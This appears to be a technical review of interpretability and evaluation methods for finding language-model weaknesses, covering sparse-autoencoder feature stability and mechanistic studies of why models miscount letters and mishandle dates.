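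Competency Gaps agrees almost perfectly with other ways of finding weaknesses, but it flags so many features that chance would produce about the same agreement. Garak is a toolkit that probes models for safety and security failures, and AutoDetect uses language models to write test questions and grade the answers. For Gemma, Competency Gaps recovered all 9 of the weak categories that garak found and all 43 that AutoDetect found. But it also flagged more than 10,000 features outside garak's categories, in a dictionary of about 16,384. Bohacek and colleagues count a category as recovered even when some of its features aren't weak. If at least 61% of the features are weak, five picked at random will include a weak one about 99% of the time.

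The number of flagged features is also hard to reconcile with the stated definition. Bohacek and colleagues define a model gap as a performance score below a threshold, set at about 0.007 for coverage, which would require the model to score almost zero. It seems unlikely that most of Gemma's features scored that low, so they may have used a looser rule for these comparisons. For Llama, the method flagged more than 8,000 features in a much larger dictionary, so its agreement with garak (3 out of 3) and AutoDetect (42 out of 43) probably means somewhat more than it does for Gemma.

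The comparison with EvalTree, which sorts questions into a tree of skills, bears more directly on whether internal features are better than human-made categories. Bohacek and colleagues ran EvalTree on MATH for all five models and compared some of its results for the small DeepSeek model with their own. EvalTree found weaknesses in Vieta's formulas (which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots), vector and matrix operations, and systems of linear equations. The weakest features in Competency Gaps included boxed numerical answers, multi-digit numbers, and C# code blocks with curly braces.

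Bohacek and colleagues call the two views complementary. A developer could easily write practice problems about Vieta's formulas, but it is much less clear how to address a weakness described as "curly braces". "Multi-digit numbers" is more promising, since it could point to a difficulty that appears in many topics and that EvalTree would scatter across its tree. Testing whether it does would require a numerical comparison, and Bohacek and colleagues only set the descriptions side by side.

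Bohacek and colleagues don't use their scores to predict failures on unseen questions or compare them with topic labels as a predictor. Both tests would be easy to add because they already have the activations and the marks. They could calculate the feature scores on half of the questions, forecast the model's success on each remaining question from the scores of its active features, and compare the squared error with that of a forecast based only on each subject's average. They report one experiment that they describe as causal validation, on a bias involving foreign names in Qwen3-4B, but a single case isn't enough to validate the scores of thousands of other features.

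### Would another SAE find the same features?

A category is of limited use if it disappears when the analysis is repeated. An SAE's weights start at random values that depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. For an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models and several kinds of SAE, although one older design was more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. They conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model really uses.

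The 30% figure also depends on how long the SAEs train, so it isn't a fixed property of language models. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a feature as matched if the other SAE has one pointing in almost the same direction (a cosine above 0.9). With dictionaries of 16,384 features, the share that matched between seeds rose during training and reached about 20% after 200 million activations. With dictionaries of 2,048 features, it was about 31% after half as much training. Two SAEs that started from identical weights but received the data in a different order matched on only 30% of their features. When the SAEs trained repeatedly on a small sample of activations, almost no features matched.

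A weak feature in one SAE may have no close counterpart in an SAE trained with a different seed. If 30% of features recur across seeds, about three features on a developer's list of ten weak ones would be expected to turn up again. This assumes that weak features are as stable as the rest, but they may be more or less stable.

Unstable features may matter less than you would expect from how many there are. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar one in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Removing or adding an unstable feature made little difference, and most unstable features responded to rare details of how a text is written.

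Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can reflect a subspace (a small region of activation space) that does recur. Two SAEs can pick out the same subspace but divide it into different features, just as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. A method like Competency Gaps might therefore do better if it scored whole subspaces, or at least left out the features that don't recur.

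Leaving out features that contribute little to the model's predictions on ordinary text could be a mistake when studying some capability failures. Letter counting depends on how a word is written, and date questions can depend on the format of the date. A rare feature that responds to an odd spelling or an unusual format could be the one a researcher needs to find.

To address the stability problem, Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis of Llama's results using the activations and SAE of Gemma, a model from a different company. The scores had a similar distribution, and the best and worst features had similar themes. For example, Llama's SAE has a feature for explaining how long things take, and the nearest match in Gemma's is a broader one for dates and sequences of numbers. Bohacek and colleagues say that the themes match but not the individual features, and they argue that themes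 are enough for discovering gaps.

That reply is fair if the aim is to suggest what to test next, but weaker if the aim is to sort failures by what happens inside the model. Gemma's activations can't contain information about how Llama in particular processes a question. If they reveal the same weaknesses, the themes probably come from the text of the questions, and the SAE is working as an elaborate automatic tagger. Bohacek and colleagues considered grouping questions with ordinary text vectors and decided against it, partly because the groups would no longer reflect anything inside the model being tested. The Gemma result weakens that reason but not their other one, which is that the individual numbers in a text vector are harder to interpret than SAE features.

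One way to test whether the method measures more than the text would be to look for questions on which the two SAEs disagree. If Llama's own features predicted Llama's failures on those questions better than Gemma's features did, that would be evidence that it does. Similar themes can't show this, because two quite different sets of features can share the same broad themes.

### Labels and absorbed features

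Even a stable feature needs a label, which a language model usually writes from texts that activate the feature strongly. The label may describe those texts well but texts that activate the feature weakly badly, and the performance score is calculated from both.

One of Llama 3.1 8B's weakest features was labelled as image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision, although the model can't process images. Bohacek and colleagues looked at the texts behind such features and found Photoshop scripts, tutorials and metadata about image editing. The feature makes sense in light of these examples, but "image manipulations" in a list of weaknesses would mislead anyone who hadn't read them. Bohacek and colleagues provide a useful web tool for looking up the examples, but checking tens of thousands of features this way is impractical.

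Bohacek and colleagues also had a language model judge which features were relevant to each benchmark. The relevant share of Llama's dictionary ranged from 4.9% to 34.5% across benchmarks. Restricting the analysis to relevant features would make the results easier to read, and they publish the judgments so that others can do this. They use the full dictionary for their main results because filtering could bias the statistics. It could also hide some of the most interesting cases, in which a feature that seems unrelated to a subject is active on the questions the model gets wrong.

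A different problem, called feature absorption, can make a feature miss cases that its label clearly covers. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that begin with s and another for the word "short". Both apply to "short", but training favors using few features, so the SAE can encode the first letter in the "short" feature and leave the general feature inactive on that word. The general feature still looks like a detector for words that begin with s, and it works on most of them.

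Absorption can badly distort the performance score. Suppose the model gets ten of twenty questions about words that begin with s right. If other features have absorbed the words in the ten failed questions, the general feature is active only on the ten successes. Its performance score is then 1.0, even though the model's accuracy on these words is 0.5. The analysis still includes the failures, but they are spread over ten features for individual words, each of which may be too rare to stand out.

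### Using neurons instead

SAE features vary with the seed because researchers have to train a second network to find them. The model's MLPs already contain units, called neurons, that stay the same unless someone retrains the model. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because they expected single neurons to respond to confusing mixtures of things.

This expectation may have been too pessimistic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so a description in terms of neurons needs about as few active parts. This let them trace circuits through the neurons without an SAE. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Goodfire, which made the SAE for Llama in Competency Gaps, also considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already. He predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*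 that researchers will use different tools for MLPs, attention and the residual stream.

Competency Gaps could use neurons instead of SAE features, but researchers would have to score each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as if they belonged to two features. The performance formula assumes that activations are never negative, which is true of SAE features but not of the neurons in many models. If a neuron has activations of 2 and −1 on two questions and the model gets only the first one right, the formula gives 2 ÷ 1 = 2, but an accuracy can't be higher than 1.

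With neurons, two teams studying the same model would at least start from the same list of units. They would still have to label the units, and a low score could still reflect hard questions or a hard topic. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons across its 32 layers, compared with roughly 65,000 features in the SAE that Bohacek and colleagues attached to a single layer, so even more units would look weak by chance. Some failures may also begin outside the MLPs. If an attention head copies the wrong date to the position where the model compares two dates, the neurons there may process that wrong date correctly.

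### Learning features from performance

An SAE learns its features without any information about which questions the model gets wrong, so the features may not correspond to failures. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, includes performance in the data from which it learns features. It represents each word in a text by a vector that describes the word's context, combined with the probabilities that two language models gave to the word. It then learns features from these vectors and looks for the ones on which one model does consistently better than the other.

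The features can be very specific. One covers the word "were" in phrases such as "if you were", and another covers exclamation marks after emotional statements. Models are usually compared on ordinary text by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text on average. A difference on one use of "were" would have almost no effect on that average. Tjuatja and Neubig compared models across sizes, families and types of training after the initial stage, and found contexts with meaningful differences that perplexity alone doesn't show.

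BehaviorBox is better suited than Competency Gaps to finding patterns in performance, because features unrelated to performance are less likely to emerge. But it is further from a mechanism, because its vectors describe the text and the models' outputs, not the activations of the models it compares. It also measures how well a model predicts the next word, not whether it answers questions correctly. A model could predict the word "not" accurately and still fail to account for it when answering a question.

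Using performance to build the features also makes it easier to fit chance patterns, so a feature is convincing only if it shows the same difference in performance on text that wasn't used to find it.

Another way to compare two models is to learn features from their activations, as Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) do in a paper also called *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They use differences between the features to attribute performance gaps to particular capabilities. But any method that looks for differences will overlook a weakness that both models share. If neither model can count the r's in "strawberry", comparing them may reveal nothing unusual about the question.

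## Are letter-counting mistakes caused by tokenization?

People usually blame tokenization when a language model miscounts the r's in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". The number that stands for "berry" does not indicate that two of the letters are r's.

That is correct, but a model could count letters without receiving them if it had learned how many of each letter every token contains.

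### Letter counts add up across tokens

"Straw" has one r and "berry" has two, so "strawberry" has three. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) proves that however a string is split, the count for the whole string is the sum of the counts for its pieces. With GPT-4's tokens for "strawberry", the sum is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could store a count for every letter in every token and add up the relevant ones. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so storing counts for 26 letters would take about 2.6 million small numbers, which isn't much for a model with billions of parameters. Boman reports no experiments, so the argument shows only that a token-based model could count letters correctly, not that any model does it this way.

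Tokenization does make such a table harder to learn. The tokens for a word change with capital letters, spaces and punctuation. Rabe and colleagues list variants of "strawberry" that use 22 different tokens, and "apple" appears in GPT-4's vocabulary 11 times. The model has to learn the spelling of each version separately, from whatever text happens to contain it.

Some letter questions can't be answered by adding up the answers for each token. "Straw" has five different letters and "berry" has four, but "strawberry" has eight, because both pieces contain an r. To find the position of the b, a model needs the length of everything before "berry" and the position of the b within "berry". If token boundaries cause mistakes, they should cause more of them on questions like these than on simple counts.

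### Which words do models get wrong?

*CharBench* can be used to check this. It draws on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters, with each length equally represented, and includes four kinds of question about them. It tests seven models, all now old, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Llama models. The prompt required a reply with only a number, so the models couldn't write the letters out first.

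The table gives averages over the seven models. The last four columns are correlations with accuracy. A negative number means models do worse as the property increases, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Task | Accuracy | Word length | Correct answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token holding the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 77.3% | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.05 | n/a |
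| Count the different letters | 48.0% | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.14 | n/a |
| Find a letter's first position | 43.6% | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Find a letter's last position | 32.4% | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

When models count one letter, the number of tokens hardly matters. It accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in accuracy (the squared correlation), while the true count accounts for about 9%. GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, shows the same contrast, with correlations of 0.01 for the number of tokens and −0.34 for the true count.

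Tokenization matters more for finding a letter. For GPT-4o, the length of the token that holds the letter has the strongest correlation of any property measured, at −0.25 for first positions and −0.26 for last positions. This makes sense if the model has to learn where each letter falls within a token, since a long token has more positions to learn. The number of tokens also has a somewhat stronger correlation when models count different letters, as one would expect from the strawberry example. But longer words tend to have more tokens, and word length has a much stronger correlation.

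The result for counting one letter might have little to do with counting. Most letters that appear in a short word appear only once, so a model that always answered "1" would often be right, and all its errors would be on words where the letter appears more than once. Its accuracy would depend heavily on the true count and not at all on the tokens. *CharBench* balances its words by length but doesn't mention balancing the answers. It also found that models tend to undercount, so a habit of answering "1" could explain part of the correlation.

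The weak correlation with the number of tokens also doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause. All seven models use tokens, so *CharBench* compares words split into more tokens with words split into fewer. A model that hadn't learned the spelling of most tokens could do badly on both.

For forecasting, it is awkward for interpretability that the true count has the strongest correlation with counting errors, because a simple program can work it out from the question. Still, these results suggest that the tag "needs letters" is too broad, since counting and locating seem to go wrong for partly different reasons. The errors themselves point the same way. Different models' errors barely overlap when they count a letter, but most models share many errors when they look for its last position. (GPT-4o is an exception.)

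### Where is the spelling stored?

The obvious place to store a token's spelling is its embedding, the starting vector that the model looks up for each token. The spelling never changes, so the model wouldn't need context to retrieve it. Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested this in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* on four models with about 7 billion parameters each.

The first test was whether the models could spell. Given three examples, each model had to write out single tokens of at least five letters, with spaces between the letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of the tokens perfectly, and Amber, the weakest model, 59%.

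Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to identify the first five letters of each token from its embedding. For the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time but did steadily worse on later letters. For Amber, even the first letter was much harder to recover. The embeddings therefore don't seem to contain the full spelling, at least not in a form these probes could extract.

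The rest appears in later layers. Hiraoka and Inui probed the models just before they wrote each letter, such as the k that should follow "token: t o". In most of the models, the probes' accuracy rose in the early layers, dipped in the middle ones and then jumped. They call the layer where it jumps the "breakthrough", and in Llama 3 8B it comes slightly before the halfway point. In three of the four models, this was also the layer whose attention heads focused most on the token being spelled.

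Hiraoka and Inui also ablated neurons in Llama 3 8B. Ablating the 100 most influential neurons for the third letter or a later one reduced accuracy considerably more than ablating those for the first or second. They conclude that models learn spelling as a separate task and don't simply read the letters off the embedding.

The late probes are less informative about stored knowledge than the embedding probes. Near the final layer, the model is about to write the letter, so a probe there can succeed by detecting the planned output. The model can also use the letters it has already written. It can't do this when it must give a count immediately, which may be why models can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

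### Do models compute the right count and then lose it?

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) studied models that had to answer immediately. The researchers generated 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took each model's most likely next token as its answer. The correct answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, so always answering "1" would score 33%. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, including base models, which are trained only to continue text, and versions trained to follow instructions.

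The base models scored close to 33%. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to almost everything, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly regardless of the question. Most of the instruction-following versions alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%. The average on *CharBench* was much higher, at 77%, but a good part of the difference is probably because the correct answers in this test were balanced.

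Datta and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower on words with more tokens, which seems to contradict *CharBench*. But words with more tokens are usually longer and have more repeated letters. A model that answers "1" will do worse on these words even if the number of tokens has no effect.

#### The probe results

For each letter, Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the count from the activations at every layer. They tested the probes only on words that weren't in the training set. In Qwen2.5-3B, the results depended on the position of the probe:

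| Where the probe reads | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | The count within that token | Over 90% in early layers |
| The last token of the word | The count for the whole word | Reliably over 80% |
| The end of the prompt | The count for the whole word | Below 80% |

The model produces its answer at the end of the prompt, so some of the information seems to get lost before it reaches that point. When the model answered wrongly, the correct count was still recoverable from earlier positions.

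This fits with the weak embeddings Hiraoka and Inui found, because the two experiments tested different information. A model can represent that a token contains two r's without representing which letter comes fourth. Datta and colleagues also probed the layers after the embedding, where the model could have added information.

The whole-word result is weaker than it looks, because the probe may be doing the counting. The test words were new, but many of their tokens could also have appeared in the training words. A probe could learn to associate the token "ness" with two s's and add this to the counts for the other tokens it detects. The model's activations would then only need to encode which tokens are in the word. The single-token result doesn't have this problem, since Datta and colleagues kept the training and test tokens separate.

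#### The last layers

Datta and colleagues next used the logit lens to find where in a model the wrong answer becomes more probable than the correct one. For about 100 questions that the model got wrong, they measured the gap between the two probabilities at each layer.

The gap widened mainly in the final layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer contributed about 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer about 9, and the last MLP about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP contributed about 7.5 points, almost all of the effect. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress a correct count that the model has already computed.

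"Suppress" may be too strong. The measurement only includes questions the model answered incorrectly, so the gap has to be positive by the last layer. It probably starts near zero, because early layers tend to give little probability to any digit under the logit lens. The gap also widens whenever the wrong answer gains probability, even if the correct one loses none. If Qwen's last layers raised the probability of "1" on every question, they would seem to suppress the correct answer when it is 2 or 3, but would make the correct answer more likely when it is 1.

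An ablation would be a better test. If the late components override a usable count, switching them off should raise accuracy well above 33%. If the model has no usable count, it would probably give another default answer. Datta and colleagues didn't run this experiment.

#### Moving activations between prompts

They did use activation patching, with pairs of prompts such as one asking for the a's in "apple" (one) and another asking for the a's in "ada" (two). They copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much of the preference for "1" returned:

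share restored = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" is the preference for "1" on the "apple" prompt, "corrupted" is the preference for "1" on the "ada" prompt, and "patched" is the preference after copying. Suppose the clean preference is 1 logit and the corrupted preference is −1 logit. If copying one component's activations raises the preference on the "ada" prompt to −0.9, the component has restored 0.1 ÷ 2, or 5%, of the difference.

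In the middle layers, information about the word and the letter started moving to later positions, but no attention head seemed to specialize in carrying it. Individual effects were mostly below 5% and spread over many layers. This makes it harder to sort questions by mechanism, since there is no obvious letter-counting component to look for.

One attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer had a restoration score of about −10% to −15%, meaning that copying its activations from the "apple" run made the correct answer for "apple" less likely. This is better evidence of a harmful late component than the logit lens provides, because it comes from an intervention. But Datta and colleagues could only use prompt pairs where the model favored the correct answer to the first prompt and changing the prompt clearly weakened that preference. Such pairs may not be typical of models that mostly guess.

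#### Size and written reasoning

Datta and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't help, because the larger models in the experiment had the same problems as the smaller ones. But the experiment only covered models of up to 9 billion parameters. On *CharBench*, which also allowed no written reasoning, GPT-4o counted letters correctly 89% of the time and Mistral 7B 72%. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama 3.3 70B scored only 62%.

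Counting letters is easier for a model that can write before it answers. If it spells the word out, each letter typically becomes a separate token, so the model no longer has to recall which letters a longer token contains, although it can still miscount repeated tokens. Boman suggests testing whether the model uses the written letters by putting a correct spelling into the text before it answers, then a corrupted one. If it does, the correct spelling should improve its count and the corrupted one should make it worse.

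### Does giving models the letters fix the problem?

If models miscount because they lack information about letters, supplying that information should reduce the errors. Two repairs test this prediction. Boman warns that changing one stage can reduce errors even if that stage is not their only cause.

#### Adding spelling to the embeddings

Rabe and colleagues trained two models with roughly 800 million parameters on the same data in the same order. One had ordinary embeddings. In the other, each embedding was the average of an ordinary one and a summary of the token's first 16 bytes, including their order. (A byte is the basic unit in which computers store text, and an English letter takes up one.)

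| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse a word | 0% | 0% |

Counting accuracy more than doubled, which is good evidence that missing information about letters causes some of the errors. But the second model still got nearly three quarters of the counting questions wrong, even though the test words had at most 10 letters and their full spelling was in the embeddings. When asked to reverse a word, both models wrote it forwards. They were small and had little training by current standards, so a larger model might make better use of the same information.

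The new embeddings also made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text, but most of that gain doesn't seem to come from correct spelling. When Rabe and colleagues gave each token the spelling of another random token, about three quarters of the gain remained. They report only text prediction for this version. Its counting score would have helped show whether the correct letters caused the improvement in counting.

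#### Converting a model to bytes

The more drastic repair is to have a model read bytes instead of tokens. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to read bytes without training a new model from scratch. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*, according to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

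The converted model, Bolmo, keeps Olmo's main layers and adds a small network at each end. The first network reads the bytes and combines them into patches. The main layers process these patches much as they used to process tokens, and the second network turns the results back into bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues first trained the new parts to imitate the original model while leaving the main layers unchanged, and then trained everything together. The conversion took less than 1% as much training as a typical initial training run.

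In the news report *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進*, 何 (2026) writes that Bolmo scored 78.1 on tasks involving individual characters, compared with 54.3 for the original Olmo 3. These tasks include spelling and reversing words and swapping or deleting letters, so the scores don't directly measure counting. The researchers also converted versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3. General abilities stayed about the same, although the converted models were slightly less likely to write working code at the first attempt. The largest had about 8 billion parameters.

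Some of the 24-point improvement might come from practice. Minixhofer and colleagues included 75 million tokens of letter exercises in Bolmo's training data, but excluded the test questions. To separate the effect of bytes from that of extra training, they also continued training a token-based Olmo 3 on the same data. That model is a fairer comparison than the original Olmo 3, which 何 cites.

Bolmo's results also suggest that cutting text into chunks does little harm if the chunks carry information about their spelling. In the first stage of training, the new network learned to place patch boundaries where the old tokenizer would have, with more than 99% accuracy. The main layers therefore still received pieces of about the same size, but each piece came from a network that had processed its letters. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Bolmo also writes its answers byte by byte, which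 could help with tasks such as reversing a word.

### Can the newest models count letters?

By November 2025, the leading chatbots could answer the strawberry question when asked directly, but Rabe and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes on altered versions, including one that misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r. In January 2026, they collected examples that they consider evidence that developers had trained models specifically on the strawberry question. Altered questions are therefore a better test, because a model that has memorized "three" will be wrong about a spelling with four r's.

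Rabe and colleagues picked these examples by hand after what they describe as a few attempts. The examples prove that the failures existed but don't show how common they were.

Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a more recent failure from September 2026. ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's, when it has four, even after spelling the word correctly. Landymore notes that the mistake wasn't GPT-6's, because an OpenAI employee explained that voice mode was running an older model called GPT-Live-1. Not knowing the spelling can't easily explain this error, since the model had just produced all nine letters. However, voice models may represent spoken letters differently from written ones, so this error might not have the same cause as errors in text.

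There seem to be no published results for the strongest models of late 2026 from a test on the scale of *CharBench*. These models can usually reason in writing or run a short program before they answer, so they should rarely miscount the letters in an ordinary word. But that wouldn't show whether they can count letters in a single step. A test of single-step counting would have to rule out written reasoning and code, use unfamiliar or invented words, and balance the correct answers so that a model couldn't do well by always answering "1".

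## Why do models get dates wrong?

Tokenizers also split dates into pieces. Llama 3's tokenizer cuts "10271606" (27 October 1606 in American order) into "102", "716" and "06", none of which is the day, the month or the year. Models might get dates wrong because of such splits, or because they lack an orderly internal representation of time. In the second case, they could read a date correctly and still fail to calculate with it. Competency Gaps found that a feature for historical dates was among Llama's lowest-scoring, but either problem could cause that.

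### Do badly split dates lead to more errors?

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, score a tokenizer by comparing its output with an ideal split into year, month, day and separators. The score, F, adds up four penalties:

F = 0.10 × broken component + 0.10 × lost separator + 0.05 × extra tokens + 0.30 × divergence

The first two terms are 1 if the problem occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Divergence is one minus the cosine similarity between the two sets of token counts, so it is 0 when the tokens match and 1 when they have nothing in common. In the Llama 3 example, the tokenizer breaks the components (0.10), has no separators to lose, produces three tokens just like the ideal split, and matches none of them (0.30), which gives 0.40. (Not every published score follows the formula. For a tokenizer that cuts the same date into eight single digits, the formula gives 0.65, but the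 published score is 0.55.)

Bhatia and colleagues had models answer questions about a passage for a given date, decide whether two differently written dates were the same, and do date arithmetic, such as finding the date 10,000 days before another. The table lists fragmentation and then accuracy for three of the models.

| Model | Before 2000 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2025 | After 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
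| OLMo-2-7B | 0.15, 49% | 0.14, 62% | 0.07, 74% | 0.25, 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29, 45% | 0.28, 49% | 0.27, 50% | 0.30, 43% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.58, 59% | 0.55, 65% | 0.49, 67% | 0.58, 56% |

All three models do best in the period where their tokenizer splits dates least. Across six models and four periods (24 data points), the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy is −0.61. But Llama's fragmentation hardly changes between periods, while its accuracy varies by about 8 points. Recent dates are probably also the most common in training text, which could help a model however its tokenizer splits them.

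A second correlation, of −0.42 across six date formats and six models, deserves little weight because some of the accuracies used to calculate it look like copying errors. Phi's three scores on dates without separators (39.15%, 41.68% and 43.00%) are identical to Qwen2.5 0.5B's scores for the first three periods.

The results by task suggest that splitting dates into tokens isn't the main obstacle. Even the smallest models could tell whether two dates were the same at least 88% of the time (guessing would give about 50%), but accuracy on date arithmetic ranged from 24% to 65%. Models with the same tokenizer also differed greatly on arithmetic, with OLMo-2-7B getting 65% right and OLMo-2-1B getting 26%.

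Larger models may be better at recombining the pieces of a date. Bhatia and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of four Qwen2.5 models to tell whether two differently formatted dates were the same. The table gives the first layer in each model where the probe reached 80% accuracy.

| Model | Total layers | 1600–2010 | 2010–2025 | 2025–2599 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 12 | never | 12 |
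| 1.5B | 28 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| 3B | 36 | 8 | 21 | 8 |
| 7B | 28 | 4 | 17 | 4 |

The two larger models reached the threshold much earlier on past and future dates, but not on recent ones. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that tokenizers split the "20" in recent years unevenly. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen's tokenizer, which always cuts numbers into single digits. A simpler one is that two different dates from 2010–2025 are never more than 16 years apart, while two from the other ranges can be centuries apart. A probe could often reject those pairs from the difference in century, without recovering the full dates.

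### A test in five languages

A follow-up in 2026 compared the two explanations directly. The researchers started with 750 English questions, 250 each on date arithmetic, time zone conversion and how an event relates to a date. They translated the questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger. They wrote each date in four formats, including local ones such as the Islamic calendar in Arabic and the lunar calendar in Chinese. They then gave the resulting 15,000 items to 20 models.

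The new fragmentation score uses the same four penalties. To check the weights, five computer science students rated 100 split dates from 1 (intact) to 5 (severely fragmented). The weights that best fit their ratings were close to the original proportions, with half the total on divergence, about a fifth each on broken components and lost separators, and a tenth on extra tokens.

The table applies the four terms to the same date in English and Hausa, as split by Gemma 3's tokenizer. The comma counts as a separate unit in the token counts and divergences.

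| Term | "October 10, 2034" | "Oktoba 10, 2034" |
|---|---|---|
| Broken component | Yes (day and year) | Yes (month, day and year) |
| Lost separator | No | No |
| Extra tokens | 4 | 6 |
| Divergence | About 0.68 | About 0.86 |
| Published score | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The tokenizer keeps "October" whole but cuts the Hausa "Oktoba" into "O", "kt" and "oba", so the Hausa date scores worse on the last two terms. The first term is the same for both dates because it doesn't count how many components are broken.

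This example is not typical. For ordinary calendar dates, every tokenizer in the comparison has a lower average fragmentation score in Hausa than in English. Qwen3's averages are 0.32 in Hausa and 0.44 in English, yet Qwen 3 4B got 9% of the Hausa questions right and 55% of the English ones. Fragmentation therefore can't explain why the model does worse in Hausa, although it might explain which Hausa questions are hardest.

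The researchers called their measure of internal order "temporal linearity". They fitted linear probes to predict the day, month or year from a model's activations, then calculated R², the share of the variation that each probe captures. If the years in a test have a standard deviation of 10 and the probe is typically off by 2, R² is 1 − 2²/10², or 0.96. A high value means later years lie further along some straight line in the activations.

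| Language | Correlation of fragmentation with date arithmetic | Correlation of linearity with average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | Weak | 0.75 |
| German | Weak | 0.44 |
| Arabic | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | −0.97 | 0.10 |

The linearity correlations compare models, so each uses at most 20 points. The number of points in the fragmentation correlations is less clear. The points don't seem to be individual models, because in Hausa GPT-OSS 20B has one of the lowest fragmentation scores (0.13) but averaged only 2%, while Gemma 3 4B has a score of 0.33 and averaged 46%. They may be averages for the four date formats. With only four points, a correlation at least as strong as −0.89 would arise by chance 11% of the time, and one at least as strong as −0.97 would do so 3% of the time.

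The researchers also ran a regression on 285,000 single answers from 19 models, allowing for the fact that some questions are harder and some models better. They grouped Arabic and Hausa as low-resource languages, meaning that models have relatively little training text in them, and the other three as high-resource. Each coefficient gives the effect of raising a predictor by one standard deviation:

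| Languages | Predictor | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Fragmentation | −0.126 | Below 0.001 |
| High-resource | Fragmentation | 0.009 | 0.056 |
| High-resource | Linearity | 0.087 | Below 0.001 |

If the regression is linear, one standard deviation more fragmentation lowers accuracy in the low-resource languages by about 13 percentage points. If it uses log-odds, the drop is closer to 3 points. The paper also emphasizes an interaction between fragmentation, linearity and language type (0.016, p = 0.021). But this mainly shows that the joint effect of fragmentation and linearity differs between the two groups of languages, not that the strongest predictor differs between them.

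In Arabic and Hausa, the best predictor of failure at date arithmetic seems to be how the tokenizer splits the date, while in English and Chinese it seems to be how the model represents time. A developer who saw only a low score for date arithmetic wouldn't know which problem to work on.

However, neither predictor gives internal evidence about a particular question. Calculating fragmentation requires only the tokenizer, not the model's activations. Linearity does come from the activations, but each model has only one value per language. That value can help rank models, but it can't show which English questions a model will miss.

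The results are also correlations. A model with more or better training might have both a more orderly representation of years and better arithmetic, without one causing the other. The models had to answer directly, which may have put some at a disadvantage. Qwen3 14B averaged 17% across the five languages, compared with 42% for the much smaller Qwen3 4B. Most of the models are small, and all are well behind the best current ones.

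A stronger model may not have the same trouble with Arabic. *Benchmarking Multilingual Temporal Reasoning in LLMs* (Mazzia, Pollastrini and colleagues, 2026) also asked for direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 got 96.7% of the Arabic questions on arithmetic, durations and recurring events right, compared with 94.9% in English. But the dates were in a standard year-month-day format, so the Arabic ones may not have been badly split. Accuracy on these tasks stayed about the same for dates up to 2095, but accuracy on weekdays and on when a week begins and ends fell sharply for most models after 2050, which suggests that the models were recalling those answers instead of calculating them.

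### Does the model use its representation of time?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 to 8, the number for August, to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could find the answer by moving halfway around.

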